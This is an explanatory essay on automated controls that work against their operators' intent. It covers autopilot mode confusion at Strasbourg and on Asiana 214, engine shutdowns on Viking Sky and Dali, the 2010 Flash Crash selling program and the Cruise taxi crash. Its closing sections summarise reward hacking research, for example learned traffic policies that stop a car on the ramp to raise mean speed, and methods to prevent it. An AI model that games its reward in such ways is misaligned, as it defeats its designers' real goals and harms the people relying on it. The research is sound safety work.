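Nobody can be certain what the pilots believed, and *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) says only that the evidence "suggests" an inadvertent selection. But its table of accidents and incidents includes two earlier A320 flights that make this explanation more convincing. In July 1988, a crew approaching Gatwick programmed a three-degree descent while the autopilot was in vertical speed mode, and almost landed three miles short. In June 1990, a pilot approaching San Diego set 3,000 feet per minute instead of 3.0 degrees. The crew caught the error only after the aircraft had gone well below its planned path and its minimum altitude. Three crews had made much the same mistake in under four years, which suggests a problem with the design of the panel more than with any one pilot.

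At Strasbourg, the autopilot did what the crew had commanded, but in a mode they did not know they were in. No indirect mode change was involved. The 1994 crash of an A300 at Nagoya also began with a mode the crew had selected by accident.

### Asiana 214

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 from Seoul hit a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco in clear weather. Three of the 291 passengers died. The pilot flying was an experienced captain but new to the 777, and the captain supervising him was on his first flight as an instructor. *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2014) describes the sequence of events.

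An air traffic controller had asked the crew to keep their speed at 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway, and by that point they were much too high. To descend faster, the pilot selected a mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has set. Less than a minute earlier, he had set that altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below 3,000 feet, so it began to climb.

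The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In flight level change mode, this had the side effect of switching the autothrottle, which normally controls speed, to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not adjust thrust. He believed the autothrottle would resume controlling speed after he moved the levers. He also relied on a feature that activates the autothrottle if the aircraft gets too slow, but this did not work in HOLD, as NTSB investigator William Bramble explained in a presentation that AeroSafety World reported.

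Turning off both pilots' flight directors at the same time could also have saved them, because the autothrottle would have returned to speed mode and held the approach speed of 137 knots. Asiana pilots had an informal practice of switching both off and then turning one back on. This crew loosely followed it, but the two switches were never off together, so the autothrottle stayed in HOLD.

At 500 feet above the airport, the aircraft was at the correct speed of 137 knots, but it was slowing quickly with the engines at idle. It was descending at 1,200 feet per minute, fast enough to lose the remaining 500 feet in 25 seconds. The instructor took about 17 seconds to notice the low speed, and the pilot flying took at least 24. The crew recognised the problem at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, which was too late.

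A label announcing the change to HOLD was highlighted for ten seconds, but none of the three pilots in the cockpit saw it. The pilot flying had not called out that he had selected flight level change, and the instructor was probably busy with the flaps. Bramble also noted that the pilot never trimmed the aircraft after disconnecting the autopilot. He was already pulling the column with 15 to 20 pounds of force, so he was less likely to feel the extra pull that the falling speed required.

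The NTSB put the crew's handling of the descent first in its statement of probable cause, and listed the complexity of the automation and poor descriptions of it by Boeing and Asiana as contributing factors. Asiana argued that inconsistent autothrottle logic had disabled the aircraft's minimum speed protection, according to AIN (2014), and KQED reported that American and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem before the crash. These positions are compatible, because the crew could have avoided the crash by watching its airspeed, and an autothrottle that reactivated from HOLD at low speed would probably have prevented it too.

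More than ten years after the accident, the FAA (2024) ordered new software for the 777, partly because it had found the fleet's low-speed protection insufficient.

### How many changes do pilots miss?

Boeing researchers reported in 2004 that pilots fail to detect 30 to 40 per cent of mode changes, even though a green box appears around the new mode on their main display. Rosenkrans, who quotes the figure, does not explain how Boeing measured it. He also describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The displays showed each change as usual, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path.

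An FAA team that reviewed accident and incident reports in 1996 found a much lower figure, identifying a lack of mode awareness in only 6 per cent of them, according to Gawron.

These percentages measure different things. Boeing's is a share of all mode changes, including the many that pilots expect and don't need to look for. The simulator result is a share of pilots, who faced changes chosen to cause trouble. The FAA team's figure is a share of reports, and the team recognised that pilots cannot report a mode change they never notice. The team may also have counted some missed modes under other headings, such as incorrect settings, to which it attributed 28 per cent of reports. Strasbourg could have gone into either category.

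Suppose a pilot makes 200 flights a year, with ten mode changes on each, and misses 35 per cent of the changes, or 700 a year. The Dutch pilots in De Boer and Hurts's survey had only about three automation surprises a year. The miss rate and the survey figure can both be roughly right if more than 99 per cent of missed changes lead to nothing the pilot notices. In that case, pilots get little practice in catching the few that matter.

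### Better training or simpler modes

Asiana had already taught the accident pilot about the autothrottle exception. A ground instructor had warned a group of students that included him, AeroSafety World reports. The instructor had himself seen the autothrottle fail to maintain speed three times and "still didn't understand it", according to FlightGlobal. The NTSB found that the pilot had a faulty mental model of the autothrottle. That finding supports the case for training, and the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) includes several recommendations for better teaching of the system. Four years after the crash, someone who had attended the NTSB's board meeting asked a United Airlines 777 captain whether the autothrottle would wake up in HOLD, and the captain got it wrong, according to an account published by Informa Markets.

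Rushby (2001), in *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, argues that most reported surprises come from designs so poor that no plausible mental model can represent them accurately, rather than from pilots with unusually inaccurate mental models. He and his colleagues had applied model checking to autopilots in the MD-88, the A320 and the 737, and each time a plausible model exposed the surprises that pilots had already reported. The autopilots' behaviour depended on state changes that the pilots could not see, and training cannot supply that information during a flight. Three autopilots with known problems are too few to prove a claim about "most" surprises, but they show that the problem was not confined to one manufacturer.

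Rushby also draws on work by Denis Javaux, who proposed that pilots leave training with a detailed mental model and then simplify it through experience, forgetting rules they rarely use and merging rules that look alike. Pilots are likely to forget the HOLD exception, since they could fly for years without needing it. Rushby therefore proposes that designers simplify the manual's description in the same way, check the simplified version against the system, and change the system if the two disagree.

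An experiment in Toulouse tested how well pilots cope immediately after training. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, designed an autopilot and used a formal analysis, which assumed that the pilot knew the rules perfectly, to find three automatic changes that could trap a pilot who missed them. Just before the test flight, they taught ten light-aircraft pilots the rules, gave them an hour of simulator training that included all three traps, and had them explain each one and recover from it.

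In the first trap, a controller told the pilots to level off beneath another aircraft, but the autopilot climbed because the speed was close to the maximum. Nine pilots encountered this, and eight climbed too high. Afterwards all eight said they had noticed neither the mode change nor the climb, although one of them is listed in the results table as having detected the conflict. In the second, the autopilot disconnected just before reaching its target altitude. All ten pilots noticed, and seven handled it correctly. In the third, the aircraft levelled off when it should have kept descending. Nearly all the pilots noticed, but only one said he understood why, and the others said the autopilot had failed.

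It had not failed, which supports the Dutch researchers' suspicion that many of the malfunctions in their survey were cases of pilots misunderstanding equipment that worked. The experiment was small, and airline pilots have more practice with automation, but these pilots had far fresher training on the traps than an airline could give its crews.

Airline training managers told Woods and Sarter that new aircraft took longer to learn than their schedules allowed, so they taught some basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. Woods and Sarter still want more training, because automation gives pilots more to know. The NTSB also asked for better training, along with a review of how the 777's automation controls speed.

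Redesign also has limits. Pizziol and colleagues point out that an autopilot has to disconnect when the aircraft leaves the conditions the autopilot can handle, so designers cannot remove every automatic change, though they can display the reason for each one. Boeing has presented a concept with only seven modes, labelled by what the aircraft will do, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN". Pilots would have much less to remember, but they would still have to look at the label. Bredereke and Lankenau cite Hourizi and Johnson, who argue that people tend to notice whatever confirms the mode they believe they are in.

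## Hand-written objectives and protection rules

An automated control system can act against its operator's intent because its objective is wrong, even when its sensors are accurate and the operator knows which mode it is in. On most ships and aircraft and in most factories, engineers write the objective by hand as a set of numbers and rules.

The cruise ship *Viking Sky* had most of the usual kinds. Its diesel generators supplied the whole ship with electricity, including the motors that turned the propellers. The power management system had a target, which was to match the supply of electricity to the demand. It enforced a hard limit on the power of the propeller motors, so that they could not overload the generators. It also had a priority rule, which cut off non-essential circuits first when power ran short. Each engine had its own protection functions as well, and one of them amounted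 to a single line:

if oil pressure stays below the shutdown limit for 4 seconds, stop the engine

An engine's moving parts slide on a film of pressurised oil, and running without it can wreck them. The four-second delay kept a brief dip in pressure from stopping an engine needlessly. Rules like this act faster than a person could, and an inspector can read and test each one. The *Automatic shut-off* section of the US Code of Federal Regulations requires them on a ship's main propulsion machinery for any failure that could rapidly cause serious damage or an explosion.

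But the rule contains nothing about how many other engines are running, what the weather is like or how far away the rocks are.

### Viking Sky

On 23 March 2019 the *Viking Sky* was sailing south along the Norwegian coast with 1,374 people on board. One of its four generators was out of service with a broken turbocharger. Early that afternoon it began crossing Hustadvika, an exposed and notoriously dangerous stretch of water, in a storm that forecasters had predicted. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky, Hustadvika, Norway* (2024) gives the fullest account of what followed.

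Each engine had a shallow oil tank underneath it, and a pump drew the oil up through a pipe. When the ship rolled, the oil ran to one side and could leave the mouth of the pipe in the air. A fuller tank could take more rolling before this happened. These were the amounts for the three working engines, in cubic metres:

| | Engine 1 | Engine 2 | Engine 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank capacity | 7.4 | 9.0 | 7.4 |
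| Shipyard's minimum, to keep the oil in good condition | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Level when the ship was delivered in 2017 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Level measured by hand on the morning of the accident | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Automatic reading that morning | 2.3 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Oil the crew added after the blackout | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.2 |

Engines 2 and 4 were probably not running on the day of delivery, and about a cubic metre of oil drains back into the tank when an engine stops. Allowing for that, each tank held a little over half of what it had held when the ship was new.

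The level sensors had detected the shortage. A low-level alarm for engine 2 sounded on the first night out of Tromsø, and the engineer on watch acknowledged it after two seconds. Four more sounded for engine 4 between 05:02 and 09:04 on the morning of the accident. Each time, the engineer on watch acknowledged the alarm and did nothing further, and the alarm disappeared from the screen when the reading recovered within about a minute. The crew logged a heavy-weather checklist as complete, including an item to optimise the oil levels, but nobody added oil.

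The crew had stopped trusting these alarms. The automatic readings often disagreed with manual measurements, and for engine 1 a mistake in the computer's model of the tank took 568 litres off every reading. Crew and technicians had tried to fix the disagreement by changing the setting for the sensor's height above the tank floor, but this made the two measurements match at only one oil level.

The system also raised far too many alarms, about 150 in one four-hour watch that morning. It gave them all equal priority, so a shutdown for low oil pressure ranked the same as an open refrigerator door. Nobody had told the crew how much oil the tanks should contain. Engineers on a sister ship had asked the engine's maker, MAN, in 2016, and MAN referred them to the shipyard. The crew had lowered the oil-level alarm thresholds, probably to get fewer alarms. The threshold for engine 1 went from 4.5 cubic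 metres in February 2017 to 3.0 that July, and was below 2.3 by the day of the accident.

At 13:37 an alarm indicated low oil pressure in engine 4, and the control system moved some of its load to the other engines. The engineer acknowledged this alarm too, and it cleared within a minute. At 13:45 the protection functions stopped engine 4 and, a few seconds later, engine 2. The ship slowed to below 6 knots, and at that speed another automatic rule retracted the stabilisers, the fins that reduce rolling. The ship then rolled more heavily, which put the remaining engine at greater risk. The engineers restarted engine 2 at 13:56, but less than three minutes later it stopped again, together with engine 1, leaving the ship without propulsion or steering.

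About 1,000 alarms registered in the next ten seconds. The engineers concentrated on restarting the engines before they knew why the engines had stopped, and it took them 14 minutes to begin adding oil. Even when an engine had enough oil, they had to reset the alarm at the engine and then in the control room, in that order, before they could run it remotely. The ship's automatic procedure for recovering from a blackout relied on a standby generator. None was available because one generator was broken and the other three were in use, and the crew had never practised recovering from a blackout without one.

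Both anchors dragged along the seabed while the ship drifted towards the shore at about 4 knots. At 14:27 it passed over a rock 10 metres below the surface. Its hull reached down 6.5 metres, and the waves were several metres high. Both propeller motors were working by 14:37, which was 39 minutes after the blackout. By then the ship was within its own length of running aground. The first helicopter and the first tug arrived too late to have prevented a grounding. Nineteen passengers were injured, one seriously, and nobody died.

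Protection functions continued to cause trouble after power returned. The propellers sped up whenever a wave lifted them out of the water, and an overspeed rule could then shut off their motors. The chief engineer controlled the motors by hand to prevent this, and an electrician stood by to reset them whenever they still shut off.

### A disagreement about the tanks

The investigators concluded that the engines stopped because the tanks held too little oil for a rolling ship. They had a research institute simulate the same ship motion with a tank filled to the highest level MAN recommended, and the pipe stayed under at least 20 centimetres of oil.

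The investigators also found fault with the tanks. SOLAS, the main international treaty on safety at sea, requires engines to keep working while a ship rolls by 22.5 degrees and pitches by 7.5 degrees. When the first engine stopped, *Viking Sky* was rolling by only about 10 degrees and pitching by 1. The tanks were 60 to 68 per cent as tall as MAN's guidance implied, and the investigators concluded that the tanks broke the SOLAS rule even when full. They added that the ship should not have left Tromsø with a generator out of service.

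The Norwegian Maritime Authority, which supervises ships under the Norwegian flag, disagrees. It maintains that the tank design meets SOLAS and that the only problem was a lack of oil. The ships have run with fuller tanks since the accident, without further drops in oil pressure. The authority says it would have detained them if it had any doubts. It also thinks a fourth generator would not have helped, because its oil tank was low too.

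Both sides agree about what happened that afternoon but disagree about what would happen in a worse storm. Several years without a blackout are good evidence that fuller tanks are adequate in ordinary bad weather, but little evidence that they are adequate in a 22.5-degree roll, because these ships may never have rolled that far. The shipyard, the ship's classification society (the private body that approved the design) and the research institute each simulated such conditions, and in all three simulations the pipe drew in air.

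The shipyard argued that this did not matter, because in its simulation the pipe drew in air for only about a second and the engine's shutdown was delayed by four. MAN had intended the delay to prevent needless shutdowns, and told the investigators that the pipe must never draw in air, since even a brief intake can lower the oil pressure for more than four seconds. The investigators have the better argument on that point. But SOLAS does not specify how fast or in what pattern the ship should roll, so the two sides can still disagree about what counts as a pass.

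### Should the engines have kept running?

The protection function put the ship in danger by shutting down the engines, but it may also have saved them from destruction. An engine without oil pressure may not last long, and MAN warned that even a short loss of oil could cause severe damage. If the loss of oil had destroyed all three engines, the oil that the crew added later would have been useless, and the ship would almost certainly have gone aground. Instead, the crew had all three running again within two hours, and the engines got the ship out of danger.

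The counterargument is that an engine's value depends on how many others are running. A ship that stops one of three running engines loses about a third of its power and saves an expensive machine, but a ship that stops its last engine loses all propulsion. A captain drifting towards rocks would gladly sacrifice an engine for another half hour of propulsion. The rule treated both cases the same. Whether the sacrifice would have helped the ship off Hustadvika depends on how long an engine survives with intermittent oil pressure, which is hard to find out without wrecking one.

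The case against an automatic shutdown was stronger on the container ship *Dali*, which hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore on 26 March 2024. The bridge collapsed, killing six road workers. According to the NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), a loose wire caused a loss of electrical power, which stopped the pump for the main engine's cooling water. A protection function detected the low water pressure and shut down the engine. The NTSB found that this arrangement met the standards in force when the ship was built, but that it "endangered the vessel". The agency asked the ship's operator to make sure that the main engines on similar ships do not shut down automatically for this reason.

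An engine generally tolerates a short loss of cooling better than a loss of oil, because it takes time to heat up. The first blackout on the *Dali* lasted 58 seconds. The right rule therefore differs between protection functions, even on the same engine. The same problem arises with generators on a power grid, whose protection played a part in the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

### The selling program of 6 May 2010

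A rule can also leave out something important without protecting anything. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in the Flash Crash. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out $1 trillion in value, according to CNNMoney (2010).

At 2:32 p.m. a Kansas fund manager, Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The program's rule, according to the official report quoted by Mother Jones (2010), was to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "but without regard to price or time". The trader could instead have sold the contracts as one block, handed the job to a broker or managed the sale in person, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* notes.

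Tying sales to volume is normally sensible, because a busy market usually has more buyers and a large seller disturbs it less. But volume is only a proxy for the seller's real concern, which is how much the market can absorb without the price falling. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next, and at that rate the whole sale takes 83 minutes. If volume rises to 40,000, the program sells 3,600 a minute and finishes in 21 minutes, close to the roughly 20 minutes the real sale took.

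Volume can also rise because of the program itself. Suppose that other traders account for a steady 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within the minute, as one short-term trader passes it to the next. Then:

volume this minute = 10,000 + *m* × 0.09 × volume last minute

The program's sales in each of the first five minutes would be:

| Times each contract changes hands (*m*) | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Minute 5 |
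|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 | 989 |
| 5 | 900 | 1,305 | 1,487 | 1,569 | 1,606 |
| 12 | 900 | 1,872 | 2,922 | 4,055 | 5,280 |

If each contract changes hands only once, the feedback raises the rate of selling by about a tenth, and the rate then levels off. If each contract changes hands more than about 11 times (1 divided by 0.09), the selling accelerates every minute until the program runs out of contracts. The same number of people want to own the contracts in all three rows.

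The official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), describes something similar. Staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, wrote it, and the commissions themselves took no position on it. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, first absorbed the sales and then began selling too. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. The program responded to the extra volume by selling faster. At 2:45 p.m. the exchange's automatic safeguard paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover.

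The exchange's owner, CME, objected in a response reproduced by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program was running. It called the orders a legitimate hedge for a $75 billion portfolio and said the market's mood was evident well before they arrived. Share indices were already down more than 4 per cent when the orders arrived, according to the official summary reprinted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

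The 1.3 per cent figure is less reassuring than it seems, because the program did most of its selling when volume was exceptionally high, as its rule required, and much of that volume came from traders who did not intend to keep what they bought. If 75,000 contracts were less than 9 per cent of the volume during the 20-minute sale, the market traded at least 833,000 contracts in that time, or about 42,000 a minute. The day's average would have been under 15,000 a minute even if all 5.7 million contracts had traded during the six and a half hours that the stock market was open.

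CME's point about the cause is stronger. The program sold more than half of its contracts after the five-second pause, while prices were recovering, so its selling alone can't explain the fall. US authorities later alleged that a London trader, Navinder Sarao, had contributed to the crash with large sell orders he never meant to fulfil, a practice called spoofing. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. The program was probably one cause among several. Its design was still poor, because it had no instruction to slow down however far the price fell. It did this damage by following its rule as written, without finding a loophole in its objective as a learning system does in reward hacking.

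### Pulling over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, hit her and stopped. Then it pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 6 metres underneath it at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

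Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of traffic after some kinds of collision. This is sensible after a minor scrape, but Cruise did not write the rule for collisions that left a person under the car.

Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise's lawyers, traced much of the failure to perception. The software wrongly classified the collision as an impact to the side of the car. The woman's legs were in view of one camera the whole time, and the software briefly detected them, but it didn't identify them as part of a person or keep track of them. These were errors in the state estimate. An estimate that included a person under the car would have given the software a reason to keep the car where it was.

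The objective was also at fault, because it allowed the car to move while the woman's position was unknown. The software had detected her as a pedestrian before the collision and then lost her. A human driver who has just felt an impact and can no longer see a pedestrian gets out to look. The car acted as if it had established that nobody was there. Better perception would have prevented this accident, but so would a rule requiring the car to account for the missing pedestrian before moving, even with the poor perception it had.

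Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars that November. In its recall report, it described the defect as cars trying to pull over when they should have stayed still, and estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. A company could test a fleet for a long time without seeing a case that rare.

### Changing the rules, and the cost

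On a ship, designers could state the priorities explicitly, so that the last running engine reduces power and sounds an alarm instead of stopping. Regulators already make some distinctions like this. The UN shipping agency's *Unified Interpretation of SOLAS Regulation II-1/27.5* (IMO, 2010) requires large medium- and high-speed engines to shut down automatically when a detector finds oil mist, a sign of overheating that can precede an explosion. Low-speed engines need only sound an alarm and slow down. A likely reason is that a low-speed engine is often the only one driving the ship.

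To apply such a priority, each engine's controller needs data on whether the other engines are running. That requires connecting systems that designers had kept separate, and a false signal between them could let a damaged engine run until it caught fire, with people working beside it. Someone also has to decide in advance how much risk to the engine room is acceptable to protect the ship.

Another remedy is to suspend a rule under stated conditions. For example, a captain might switch off certain shutdowns before entering a narrow channel. The IMO document says that the consequences of overriding an automatic shut-off should be established and documented, which implies that some crews will do it. While the rule is off, it doesn't protect against the hazard it was written for, and a tired crew may forget to switch it on again. Automatic suspension avoids that problem, but the system has to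 recognise the right conditions, which the Cruise car failed to do. Cruise could make its cars stay put whenever the situation was unclear, but more cars would then stand in traffic, where they can block an ambulance or get hit from behind.

Limits on how fast a system can act require the least understanding of the situation. Boeing's limit on MCAS is similar, though it restricts total movement rather than speed. If Waddell & Reed had capped its program at 1,000 contracts a minute, frantic trading could not have made it sell faster, but the sale would have taken 75 minutes. After 20 minutes, 55,000 contracts would have remained unsold, worth about $3 billion at that day's prices. Each further 1 per cent fall in the index would then have cost the fund about $30 million that selling those contracts would have offset. Prices bounced back on 6 May, so a slow seller would have done well, but the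 cap would have been expensive in a lasting crash.

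## Controllers that learn from a reward

Engineers wrote the *Viking Sky*'s shutdown rule and Waddell & Reed's selling rule by hand. In reinforcement learning, they write only a scoring method, and a training program produces the rule. The score for each step is called the reward. For a cooling plant, it might be minus the energy used in the past five minutes. The rule is called the policy, and it turns current sensor readings into an action. Most policies today are neural networks, which are formulas with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers.

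Training usually starts with a policy that acts more or less at random. The training program runs the policy, adds up the reward, and adjusts the policy's numbers so that actions followed by a high total become more likely. It repeats this thousands of times, usually in a simulator, where a crash does no physical damage. The finished policy can be very good at earning reward, though no engineer decided how it should do so.

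An engineer who writes a control rule by hand relies on unstated common sense. When writing a rule for joining a highway, the engineer thinks of slowing a little, finding a gap and moving over, and doesn't consider parking on the ramp for good, even if the written objective would allow it. A training program evaluates behavior only by its score. It can try anything the policy is able to do, and if parking scores better than merging, training pushes the policy towards parking.

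### Eleven cars

In a hypothetical example, ten cars are on a highway and an eleventh is merging from a ramp, all at 27 metres per second (97 km/h). The designer wants short journeys and uses mean speed as a proxy objective. If the merging car stops on the ramp, the others no longer have to make room and can do 30 m/s. The mean speed rises from 27 m/s to (10 × 30 + 0) ÷ 11, or 27.3 m/s, even though the stopped car never completes its journey.

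Stopping one car raises the score once the other ten exceed 29.7 m/s. With a hundred cars on the highway, the others would need to exceed only 27.3 m/s, so the speed gain needed shrinks as traffic grows. Mean journey time doesn't have this flaw, because over one kilometre the ten drivers save less than four seconds each, while the stopped driver's time grows without limit.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports this behaviour in a traffic simulator, where a policy controlled the acceleration of self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. The reward was mean speed, while the true objective was a short commute. Policies with small networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Above a certain network size, the policy stopped its cars on the ramp.

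### Nine faulty rewards

That was one of nine faulty rewards that Pan and colleagues wrote on purpose for four simulated environments: road traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each policy on a faulty reward and scored it on the true one. As they enlarged the networks, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those five it fell abruptly at some size, so tests on smaller networks would have given little warning.

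The researchers sorted the faults into three kinds:

| Kind of fault | What is wrong | Example from the traffic simulator | Cases where true reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The reward counts the right things in the wrong proportions | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong concept | The reward measures something else in place of what the designer wants | Mean speed in place of commuting time | 3 of 4 |
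| Wrong scope | The reward covers only part of the area or period that matters | Speed measured only near the merge | 1 of 1 |

Nine hand-picked cases are too few to show that one kind is generally worse than another. Whether a case looked "harmless" also depended on how hard the training program searched. In Riverraid, one reward penalised jerky movement too lightly. Larger networks did no harm with it, but when Pan and colleagues trained a policy on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell. Another Riverraid reward was for staying alive without shooting, and some policies trained on it learned to trigger a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the simulation kept running.

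Whether a policy has gone wrong can depend on whose intent it is judged against. In the epidemic simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Many health officials would have been pleased with this policy, but Pan and colleagues scored it as a failure because their true reward included a political penalty for restricting people who could see few signs of infection.

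In the insulin case, the proxy was the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and the true reward was the cost of treatment for a patient who could not afford the safest option. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit would pay for about 4,200 units. The larger network's treatment still cost more overall.

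They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by measuring how far a policy's actions differed from those of a trusted one. Random guessing would score 50 per cent on their measure. On the merging example, two of their three detectors scored 53 and 55 per cent, and the third scored 71. The third did worse than the other two on several other tasks, so a designer would not have known which to rely on.

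### What makes a proxy reasonable

In most of these experiments, the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, even where the policy exploited the difference between them. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) based a definition of reward hacking on this observation in *Correlated Proxies*. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true objective under behaviour they already know. Among human drivers, for example, higher speeds go with shorter commutes.

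Their definition therefore starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is "r-correlated" if r is greater than zero in this formula:

r = average of [ (P − P₀) / σP ] × [ (T − T₀) / σT ]

P and T are the proxy and true rewards for one step, meaning one action in one situation. P₀ and T₀ are the average proxy and true rewards under the base policy, and σP and σT are the rewards' standard deviations, which measure how widely they vary around those averages. The outer average covers all the steps the base policy takes, with later steps counting for less. The result is the ordinary correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the two rewards rise and fall in exact proportion and near 0 when one does not help predict the other.

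Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on a proxy positively correlated with the true reward earns less true reward on average than the base policy. The definition excludes proxies that were never sensible, since they lack that correlation. It also gives a clear threshold, because a designer should have kept the base policy if the trained one does worse.

The definition leads to a guarantee. Let P₁ and T₁ be the average proxy and true rewards under the new policy. Then:

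(T₁ − T₀) / σT ≥ (1/r) × [ (P₁ − P₀) / σP − √((1 − r²) × D) ]

The left side is the improvement in true reward, in standard deviations. The right side rises with the improvement in proxy reward and falls as D grows. D, which statisticians call the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy has departed from the base policy. For each step, the calculation divides the share of time the new policy spends on that action in that situation by the base policy's share, then subtracts 1. D is the average of the results over the new policy's steps.

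Suppose r is 0.8 and training has raised the proxy reward by one standard deviation. If D is 1.44, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.35 standard deviations. If D is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. If the new policy does something the base policy never does, D is infinite and there is no guarantee. Human drivers almost never stop permanently on a ramp, so a policy that does so has a very large D.

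### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer can't see the true reward during training but can estimate D, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies to maximise the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to the square root of D. They tested this in simulators that Pan and colleagues had used, but swapped the proxy and true rewards in the insulin task, so that the proxy put the cost of insulin first and the true reward was the patient's health.

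The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where closer to zero is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Insulin | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Trained on the proxy with the penalty | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

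Training on the proxy alone gave very poor results in traffic, insulin dosing and the epidemic. With the penalty, the policies beat the base policy in all three. They achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought in traffic and insulin dosing, but only 11 per cent in the epidemic. This is probably because the best response to the epidemic was very different from the base policy, and the penalty discourages good departures from that policy as well as bad ones.

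Chatbot developers commonly use a simpler penalty, which compares only the actions that two policies would choose in the same situation. With this penalty, the simulated patient in the insulin task was no healthier than under the base policy. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step chooses almost the same actions as the base policy, but the shortfalls add up and push the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. D also takes into account the situations a policy gets into, so it captures the difference.

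These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers reported the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) that a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose the penalty strength that way. They instead considered every possible true reward with a given correlation to the proxy, and trained the policy to do as well as possible on the worst of them. Their policies did better than the earlier method's in the worst case and stayed competitive on the actual true reward.

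Liu and colleagues still had to choose r. They tried several values and kept 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin, which gave the best worst-case results, but they acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose it. They also found that in the earlier method, a second neural network, which estimates D, had received too little training, so the policy could still enter situations that the base policy never met. Training that network for longer greatly reduced this.

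### Repairing the reward

A designer can also correct the reward itself. Engineers already do this by hand when they train a policy, see what it does, edit the reward and try again. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automated the editing. Their program trains a policy on the current reward and pairs the policy's runs with runs from a reference policy. A judge picks the better run in each pair. The program uses these choices to learn a correction to add to the reward, then trains a new policy and repeats the process.

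Many corrections could make the reward agree with the judge. The method favours those that lower the reward for the worse run and leave the better run's unchanged, because most hacked rewards are too high for some bad behaviour. It is also designed to avoid changing the reward where it already ranked a pair correctly. In traffic, epidemic and insulin simulations and a small gardening puzzle, the repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy. These policies also matched or beat those from every other method tested, usually after fewer comparisons.

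Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated the judgements of these runs from the true reward, with some random error, because labels from human experts would have cost too much. In the insulin task, a human judge would have had to compare two 20-day records of readings and doses. People might do that badly, or make consistent mistakes that random error doesn't imitate. The repair also wasn't always permanent. When the researchers continued training on the repaired insulin reward, the patient's results eventually got worse, which suggests that the repaired reward still differed from the true one in a way that longer training could exploit.

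### Learned controllers in use

There is much less evidence from the field than from simulators. The most detailed account is *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Luo, Paduraru and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building controls. Their learned controller ran the plant that chills water for air conditioning at a university, and another in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. It alternated daily with Trane's hand-written rules for three months at each site, and used about 9 per cent less energy than the rules at one and 13 per cent less at the other.

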